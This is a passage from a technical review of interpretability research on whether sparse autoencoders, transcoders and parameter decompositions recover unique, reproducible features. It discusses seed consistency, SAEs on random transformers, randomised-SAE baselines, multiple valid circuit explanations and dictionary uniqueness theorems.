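How Song and colleagues chose their settings probably matters more. For each type of SAE, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest consistency across three runs. That is a fair way to show what is attainable, but it makes 0.80 a best case, which an analyst should not expect from an SAE tuned for something else.

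This may also be why the two studies rank the architectures differently. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 overlap more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK and the closely related BatchTopK were the most consistent on Pythia. They trace part of the ReLU SAE's lower score to its many rarely active latents, which match poorly. The ranking evidently depends on the model, the settings or both, and neither study shows that one architecture is more stable in general.

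The absolute value in the formula makes the measure more lenient. Suppose one run returned the basis $e_1, e_2$ from the first section's example and another returned $u_1, u_2$. The best pairing matches $e_1$ with $u_2$, at a cosine of −0.8, and $e_2$ with $u_1$, at 0.8, for an average of 0.80. But an SAE latent cannot be negative, so latents with directions $u_2$ and $-u_2$ are not interchangeable. Without the absolute value, the best average is 0.60. Opposite pairs like this may be rare in real dictionaries, which have many more directions to choose from.

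Song and colleagues also report how similarity depends on how often a latent is active.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latents that activate more often recur more reliably. But this dictionary has few very rare latents, and dropping every latent below 54 activations per million would raise the average only from 0.83 to 0.85. Frequency therefore explains more about which latents recur than about the overall average. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the rarest latents recurred least, but many other orphans were active more often than latents that recurred in all eight other runs.

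Song and colleagues cite a uniqueness theorem from research on sparse coding in support of their position. If exactly $k$ latents are active on each input, reconstruction is perfect and no two sparse combinations coincide, then suitable data determine the dictionary's directions except for their order and scale. But for 16,384 latents with two active at a time, the set of examples used in the theorem has about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ members, while their training text has 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also reconstruct their inputs imperfectly. The theorem therefore explains how agreement is possible, but it does not guarantee agreement for SAEs trained on language models.

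### Harmless disagreement and misleading agreement

Two runs can disagree even when both have found the network's features. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The comparison between runs includes the 80 surplus latents, which training can use in many ways. If the 80 useful latents agreed at 0.95 between runs, the surplus latents would need to average 0.59 to give the overall 0.77.

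With 800 features and only 80 latents, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Agreement of 0.60 for a language model could mean that the dictionary is too small, and 0.77 could mean that it is too large. Both problems can occur in the same dictionary. In artificial data where some groups of features were much more common than others, the common groups received more than a proportional share of the latents and the rare groups too few.

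Two runs can also find the same plane but divide it differently, as with the $e$ and $u$ bases. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in a new run. They found that stable latents carry most of what matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. In artificial data with features that span several dimensions, runs with different seeds recovered the same subspaces but not the same directions within them.

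This fits the evidence on weekdays and other curved features, where single directions were already a poor choice of unit. An analyst could test it on a real network by comparing subspaces across seeds, and high agreement would be evidence for a larger unit. But testing latents individually may miss their combined effect. If ten latents jointly perform one function, removing one might change little even though removing all ten would change a lot.

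High agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are right either. Two runs whose "starts with S" latents both leave out "short" would agree perfectly and both be wrong about the general feature. Runs can also agree on the mixed latents that result from setting L0 too low. Song and colleagues did find that agreement and accuracy rose together during training on artificial data. But if a method has a consistent bias, agreement can rise because the runs increasingly share that bias.

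Nor does similar functional behaviour guarantee reproducible latents, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes.

### Transcoders and parameter components

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decompositions of the four-layer language model with different seeds. They used mean maximum cosine similarity, which takes every unit in one run, finds the most similar unit in the other run, and averages the results:

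$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b) .$$

Several units in $A$ may share the same partner in $B$, so the score can be higher than a score based on one-to-one pairing. For SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that this makes little difference in practice.

| Units compared | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
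| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, output vectors $U$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, input vectors $V$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents clustered into components | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, $U$ and $V$ | 0.13 each |
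| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

The rows before training show the similarity expected by chance between a vector and the nearest of many random vectors. VPD is well above that level, so the runs have something in common, but few subcomponents from one run can be close copies of those from another.

One should not compare the 0.28 for whole subcomponents with the 0.81 for transcoders, because it is a stricter measure. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of two cosines:

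$$\cos\big(UV^\top,\, U'V'^\top\big) = \cos(U, U')\,\cos(V, V') .$$

The similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their vectors, so the separate averages of 0.48 and 0.52 would give about 0.25, slightly below the measured 0.28. If the best partner for $U$ usually belonged to a different subcomponent from the best partner for $V$, the measured similarity would be much lower. So the runs probably contain corresponding subcomponents, but with rather different directions.

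The transcoder results are the most informative part of the table, because only the training objective differs between the 0.81 and the 0.44. Training transcoders to match only the final output constrains the latents less than training them to match each layer's own output, since later layers may ignore part of what an earlier one produces and the transcoders can compensate for one another's errors. VPD is also trained on the final output and scores about as well as the transcoders with that objective or slightly better, so its low consistency is weak evidence against dividing weights.

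One response would be to train VPD to match hidden activations too. Bushnaq and colleagues usually avoid this because a perfect match would also reproduce interference that does not affect the model's predictions. If they are right, some of the agreement between locally trained transcoders is about noise in the network's activations. That noise would still be a fact about the network, but explaining the network's behaviour would not require it.

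Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They suggest that many optimal decompositions may exist, all equally faithful to the network's mechanisms, because networks often have many solutions that work equally well. They would like consistency across seeds but consider faithfulness closer to the real goal. Those priorities are reasonable, but the low scores do not favor this explanation over the possibility that training stopped at several imperfect decompositions. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether the decompositions from both runs withstand the same ablations and predict the same effect from removing a given mechanism.

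### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs also find plausible units in a network that has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions. One version used the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained weights, but one of them kept the trained token embeddings.

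For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used only each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

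A control shows that an SAE does not produce describable latents from just any activations, so the method is not simply creating the units itself. Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that two occurrences of "bank" had nothing in common. Description scores then fell to about chance.

In the random transformers, a token still has the same embedding wherever it appears. Random layers transform that vector but do not erase it, so an SAE can find a latent for "bank" that is easy to describe. A short calculation illustrates this. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, then

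$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. In toy experiments, random feed-forward layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The latents thus reflect something real that comes from the text and the architecture, not from training. The choice between the network and the method does not clearly cover this possibility.

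Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models that the description scores did not show. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it stayed low because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to fault the metrics, which describes the result better. A late-layer latent in a trained model may well capture something learned, but a high description score is not evidence that it does.

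The result also suggests a control for tests with several seeds. If two SAEs on a random transformer agreed as well as two SAEs on the trained one, the agreement would mostly reflect which tokens are common in the text. This explanation is most worth ruling out for frequent latents, which recur most reliably.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known features with 20 active on average. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

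When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

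TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to find them, so the other three methods failed there because of their design or training. Disagreement between two methods about a language model could have the same cause, so it doesn't by itself show that the network has no definite features.

However, the ranking of methods depends on details of the test. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka latents matched the known features worst. The average similarity was 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The benchmark's developers had found that Matryoshka latents matched best.

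For real activations, they built three partly random SAEs. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions, and only its encoder learns. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps the random directions that determine what each latent responds to, while its thresholds and decoder learn. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE lets the decoder learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

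| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately one or five latents detect a known property. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. In a separate test of descriptions, where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

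Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They use whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Most of the gaps in probing are small, though. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any property by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence about how the dictionary as a whole was learned.

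The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Shi and colleagues describe its directions as barely moving, but a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

meets the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but it does not rule out learning a large component of the feature. In the first-letter task, a cosine of only 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to determine the model's answer. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a component of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

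Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that ordinary training also leaves many directions near their starting points. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, against 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had hardly turned. This might explain some of the disagreement between seeds. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting points, and the remaining component of each points along the same feature, their cosine with each other is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Longer training would then improve agreement, as Paulo and Belrose found, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

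An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and detected properties only at chance level, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.53. On layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK variant, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The similar scores on that layer show only that the edits hardly worked for any of the variants.

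On layer 12, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that zero point, and the one with a frozen decoder scores only 0.05 above it. The two SAEs with trainable decoders, the soft-frozen one and the one with a frozen encoder, do considerably better than the one with a frozen decoder. Successful editing on this layer therefore seems to depend on learned decoder directions, which is better evidence for the latents than their descriptions or probing scores.

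## Whether a catalogue of primitives is well defined

Training a decomposition with several seeds produces only a few of the possible ways to divide a network. If the network is small enough, researchers can check nearly all of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They counted the explanations that passed the usual tests.

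### Every explanation of a tiny network

They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. A labelling was valid if the value of every gate followed from the values of the gates that feed it. These 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, which makes about 45,500 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

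An even smaller, made-up network shows how one circuit can have several labellings. It takes inputs $x$ and $y$, has neurons $a = x + y$ and $b = \max(0,\, x + y - 1)$, and outputs $a - 2b$.

| Inputs | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

$a$ is an OR gate if it counts as "on" from 1 upwards, and an AND gate if it counts as "on" only at 2. Only the OR label passes here, because two AND gates would both be off in the first two rows, where the outputs differ. If the network instead has two copies of $a$, each contributing half as much, three labellings pass, because at least one copy has to be an OR gate.

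These labellings only have to fit the network's normal behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also applied a causal test. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced one group's activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. The search found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

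The count of circuits exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit and a copy of it with one idle connection added count as two. But two different algorithms passed a causal test on the same network, and that result doesn't depend on the count.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained networks on various logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the causal one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under the causal test, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The explanation counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

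They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. The three small layers and the output contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour. Each of these circuits still works when attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many. A large network can therefore also have many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, though the part whose circuits they could enumerate was about as small as the XOR network.

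We can't extrapolate these counts to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to learn for its size than a network that computes XOR, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can enumerate its circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the sparsest explanation would resolve the ambiguity, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

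### Maps that fit any algorithm

The causal test on the XOR network assigned each intermediate value to its own neurons. In language models, a value may instead lie along a direction that many neurons share. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that gives the activation new coordinates. They then change some of these coordinates and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction (the theory behind such tests) doesn't require that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be any invertible function.

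They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that one can list the possible inputs, as with texts, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

The last two assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and store it in a separate coordinate. When the analyst changes that coordinate, the inverse map can return an activation that later layers turn into the answer the algorithm would give for the new value. The algorithm's computation can therefore happen in the map, while the network only has to preserve its input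 and produce outputs.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. Their algorithm for this task had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

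These maps failed on sentences with names they had not seen in training, so testing on new material can expose a spurious match. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. The accuracy of the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's performance but sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more credible but admit they cannot justify this formally.

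The theorem shows that the claim "the network contains a unit for the giver" has no definite meaning until someone states which maps may connect the unit to the activations. It does not make an SAE's latents meaningless, because an SAE has a much more limited encoder.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries, like the one Song and colleagues cite, assume that each activation $x$ is an exact sum $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains the dictionary's directions and at most $k$ entries of the code $z$ are nonzero. They also require that no two sparse codes produce the same activation.

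The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets this requirement if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as a weaker feature 2. When the requirement holds, a large enough random sample typically determines the dictionary, according to *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the dictionary and codes are unique up to a small error if the codes are diverse enough.

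With noise, it is not enough for two codes to produce slightly different activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use a stronger condition that limits how much the dictionary may stretch or shrink a code:

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

For two latents whose directions have length one and a cosine of $c \ge 0$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.9, and one code contains only the first latent and another only the second, both at a value of 1. The codes are 1.41 apart, but the activations they produce are only 0.45 apart, so a reconstruction error of similar size could hide which latent was active.

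The classical version of the condition covers every combination of $k$ latents, which is too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for latents that are active on pairs of inputs from the data. They prove that two SAEs that meet this requirement nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if their reconstruction error is low and their codes are varied enough. The disagreement approaches zero as the error does.

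Language models probably violate several of these conditions. The theorem requires that for every latent, some pair of inputs has only that latent in common. In the first-letter example, every input with the direction $c$ for "short" also has the direction $p$ for "starts with S", so no two inputs share $c$ alone, and the dictionary $\{p,\ c\}$ violates the condition. The absorbed dictionary $\{p,\ p+c\}$ satisfies it because its two latents never need to be active together. A uniqueness theorem of this kind could guarantee that two runs agree on the absorbed dictionary, whose "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

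Latents that are active together also have to vary freely in strength. Features that are either present or absent do not, and neither do the two coordinates of a point on a circle, since one nearly determines the other. Random scatter in real activations may soften this problem. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in language models. Finally, reconstruction error is not close to zero. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M missed about 15 to 18% of each activation's squared length.

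Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that an SAE with the lowest possible reconstruction error generally does not recover the true features, unless the features are so sparse that two or more are almost never active at once. They assume that the features are active independently of one another. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. If their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.2)$ and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, therefore appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

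No encoder could do better from this activation alone, because true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. The assumption of extreme sparsity is unrealistic, since real SAEs often have dozens or hundreds of latents active at once. It is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, because other theorems allow several active features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers all the features if activations follow the paper's statistical model. It is difficult to establish that the activations of language models follow it.

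Experiments by Nelson and colleagues illustrate this difficulty. They changed the TopK SAE in three ways: latents could take negative values, training penalised violations of the condition above, and the encoder refined its answer in several steps. Two runs of this SAE agreed almost perfectly on artificial data made from randomly chosen directions. On Pythia 160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs they compared, but its runs agreed least on directions and on which latents were active. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the training process, but one would also expect it if Pythia's activations violate the theorem's conditions.

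They also show that two runs can learn similar dictionaries but use them differently. Two ordinary TopK runs on Pythia had an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions, but of the 40 latents active at one position, only about 23 had their partner active in the other run. Allowing negative values, without the other two changes, raised this to about 31. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can select different latents even when they share the same dictionary. So two analysts could have similar catalogues and still disagree about which entries apply to a given sentence.

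Researchers can also change the network to meet the theorem's conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that trains a language model together with its SAE and pushes the dictionary's directions towards right angles with each other. This makes the features easier to identify, but they belong to the altered network, and the original may not have had them.

### What an analyst has to fix

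Before asking for *the* primitives of a network, an analyst has to choose a rule for when two units are the same, a level of detail, a distribution of inputs and a price for complexity. Let $C(\mathcal{D})$ be the price of a decomposition $\mathcal{D}$, counting only decompositions that restore the network's behaviour well enough on the chosen inputs. The catalogue is well defined if all the cheapest decompositions are the same under the chosen rule:

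$$C(\mathcal{D}) = C(\mathcal{D}') = \min C \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathcal{D} \sim \mathcal{D}' .$$

Even then, the answer can be fragile. Suppose the data contain only the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 5)$ from the first section's example, and the analyst allows only pairs of directions at right angles. If 51% of the activations are $(3, 4)$, the average penalty is 5.98 for the $u$ basis and 6.02 for the ordinary one, so the $u$ basis is the unique optimum. But a small change in the data would reverse the result, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum could return either basis. A useful catalogue therefore also needs to resemble the alternatives whose penalties are nearly as low.

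Whether two sets of primitives count as the same depends on what the analyst wants to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier only needs coordinates up to an affine map, because such a map preserves whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. Steering a model may only need the correct subspace for a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual units. The $e$ and $u$ bases are therefore the same catalogue entry for steering but different entries for editing.

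The level of detail determines how many units there should be. Zhang and Wang point out that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts at the chosen level, it has to omit some concepts or assign several to one latent. If it has more, some latents will stay unused or duplicate one another. An analyst who has not chosen a level cannot tell whether three latents for base64 are too many.

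How parameter components are grouped depends on how description length is measured and on the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components by minimum description length, with a weight $\alpha$ that they must choose. In a simple version of such a rule, each token that needs a component adds $\log_2 k$ bits to the description length for identifying that component among $k$, plus $\alpha$ for each unit of the component's rank.

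Take two rank-one units that are each important on $s$ tokens, and let $\rho$ be the chance that one is important on a token where the other is. Separately, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Merged, they form a component of rank two that is needed on $(2-\rho)s$ tokens, at a cost of $(2-\rho)s(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$. Treating $k$ as fixed, merging is cheaper when

$$\alpha < \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2} .$$

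The table gives two cases with $k = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 10$. The costs are in units of $s$.

| Chance $\rho$ | Threshold for $\alpha$ | Cost when separate | Cost when merged | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 46.6 | 49.9 | Two components |
| 0.9 | 59.8 | 46.6 | 36.6 | One component |

With $\alpha = 5$, both pairs would merge, and with $\alpha = 70$, neither would. The analyst still has to choose $\alpha$ when it is measured in bits, because the number of bits needed to describe one more rank depends on how precisely the analyst wants to describe it.

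The other choices also affect the result. Two units might occur together 90% of the time in Python code but only 50% of the time in general text. At $\alpha = 10$, they would be one component for Python code and two for general text. Whether they merge can also depend on how many other components the analyst has. If $k$ is 100,000, the threshold for $\rho = 0.5$ rises from 6.6 to 8.3, which changes the result at $\alpha = 7$.

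Once these choices are fixed, the network determines which units occur together, so the resulting components are not arbitrary. But a claim about how many components a network has is incomplete unless it states those choices.

### Real mechanisms, equivalent descriptions and useful tools

Researchers disagree about what this dependence on choices implies. One view is that unique mechanisms exist and better methods will find them. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They argue that without this modularity, nobody could divide a network into functional parts at all. They can also cite the toy models in which parameter decomposition recovered the known mechanisms. Components that met all the method's criteria would be strong candidates for the real mechanisms.

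Someone with this view can reply that the XOR experiment's tests were too weak. Méloux and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that an explanation should account for the whole state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Stricter tests would surely remove many of the 45,500 labelled circuits.

It is less clear that they would leave only one. Even when a network uses different parts on different inputs, there may be several ways to draw the boundaries between them, as the base64 example showed for parameter decomposition. And a method that succeeds on a toy model can find mechanisms that someone built in, but training may not give language models equally distinct ones.

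A second view, which Bushnaq and colleagues also consider possible, is that many decompositions are equally faithful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them. Philosophers of science call this contrastive underdetermination. If networks are like this, it is a mistake to look for a single correct decomposition.

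The comparison only works for decompositions that agree on every experiment, and an analyst can run far more experiments on a neural network than physicists can on most systems. Two explanations that place the same gate in different neurons may agree on every intervention tried so far and disagree on the next. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Anyone who claims that two decompositions are equivalent should therefore be able to translate one into the other, as a rotation does for the $e$ and $u$ bases, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence.

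Leask and colleagues conclude from their stitching and meta-SAE experiments that researchers should choose the units that suit the task. This avoids the search for canonical units, and Méloux and colleagues note that it has precedent in philosophy, where some philosophers judge explanations by their usefulness. As an example, they mention a recent dispute in which critics argued that one method for aligning algorithms with subspaces could activate pathways that a network does not normally use. The method's developers replied, in part, that the explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour.

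Joshi and colleagues object that analysts usually want a unit to work on new text as well as on the task they tested, which requires ruling out units that do equally well on the test but fail elsewhere. They mention SAE-based probes that stopped working when the data changed. This is a good objection to choosing units by performance on a single benchmark, especially for safety work, where an analyst needs to know when a method will fail. The objection is weaker when the use is narrow and the test covers it. Their own distinction between steering and editing implies that some tasks need only a unique subspace, not unique units.

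The notion of a feature is also in doubt, because researchers disagree about what counts as representing something. Sutter and colleagues list three hypotheses about where information lies: in particular neurons, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary nonlinear ones. A Pythia model with random weights already represents who the giver is if nonlinear maps count, but largely does not if only linear maps do. The number of features in a network therefore depends on the definition of representation, even before anyone trains a dictionary.

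Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by calling any subspace a feature and treating its meaning as a separate empirical question. This definition is clear, but it gives every activation space infinitely many features, so it cannot supply a catalogue. They also warn that people tend to see familiar concepts in structure that may not match any human concept. However, the stricter, linear definition of a feature does seem to detect learning, since the linear match for the giver improved as Pythia learned the task. This supports looking for linear features where a task suggests them, but not expecting them to account for everything a network computes.

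Zhang and Wang instead ask which units would serve human explanation. In their example, a model's prediction on a syllogism might depend on the word "Socrates" itself, on the fact that it is a name, or on its role as the subject of a premise. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the token "Socrates" does not distinguish these possibilities, so they want a separate unit for each concept. From this goal they derive five criteria for a dictionary: no duplicates, no missing concepts, one concept per latent, no unused latents and few active latents per input.

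This makes it meaningful to ask how many units there are, because the answer depends on a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. But Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody can observe all the concepts in an open-ended language model, so in practice they test whether descriptions predict when latents are active. They also accept that their criteria are not enough to support causal claims. A catalogue that meets these criteria could give people an excellent vocabulary and still omit computations they have no words for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that describing such computations may require inventing new words.

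Zhang and Wang's approach reveals a problem that averages over latents would hide. In the SAEs they examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant. A dictionary can therefore consist mostly of interpretable latents even though the ones an explanation relies on most are the least interpretable. In nearly all their comparisons on GPT-2 Small, a few latents supplied a larger share of the activation when L0 was lower. They therefore ask whether stronger sparsity produces finer units or merely suppresses weaker latents.

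### What can stay the same when the units change

An unstable list of units may still contain stable information. Subspaces are the clearest case. Removing a whole plane has the same effect whether an analyst describes it with the $e$ or the $u$ basis, and the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues recovered from artificial data were stable across seeds. In a real dictionary, it is difficult to decide which latents belong together, and if the grouping changes between runs, the subspaces will change too.

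Causal effects can also be stable, if the analyst describes the intervention without reference to the catalogue. Replacing the activation $(4, 4)$ with $(3, 4)$ has one definite effect on a given network and text. But the effect of removing the unit $e_1$ depends on the other units in the dictionary. If the dictionary contains $e_1$ and $e_2$, the activation is $4e_1 + 4e_2$, and removing the $e_1$ term leaves $(0, 4)$. If it contains $e_1$ and $u_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the same activation is $1e_1 + 5u_1$, and removing the $e_1$ term leaves $(3, 4)$. The unit has the same direction in both dictionaries, but removing it changes the activation four times as much in the first as in the second.

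Two catalogues can contain the same entry and give it different causal roles. An analyst can compare them by applying the same change to the activation and checking whether their explanations predict the same output. If the predictions match, the choice between the catalogues may not matter for predicting the effects of such changes. This result holds only for the texts and kinds of change that the analyst tested.

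Hierarchies are harder to assess. Every digit token in base64 text is also a base64 token, whatever latents a dictionary contains, so the general category always includes the specific one. But this is a fact about text, and showing that the network uses both levels would require evidence from later layers. If it does use both, two dictionaries could divide the properties into different latents and still support the same relations between general and specific properties.

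Counts are the least stable, because almost every choice affects them. The number of dimensions in a subspace is an exception, since it does not depend on which axes the analyst picks. For parameter components, an analyst could replace the single total with the value of $\alpha$ below which each pair merges. In the example above, this threshold is 6.6 for one pair and 59.8 for the other. Two analysts who prefer different values of $\alpha$ would disagree about the number of components but could agree on both thresholds. They would still need the same text and the same initial subcomponents, and VPD runs with different seeds produce different subcomponents.
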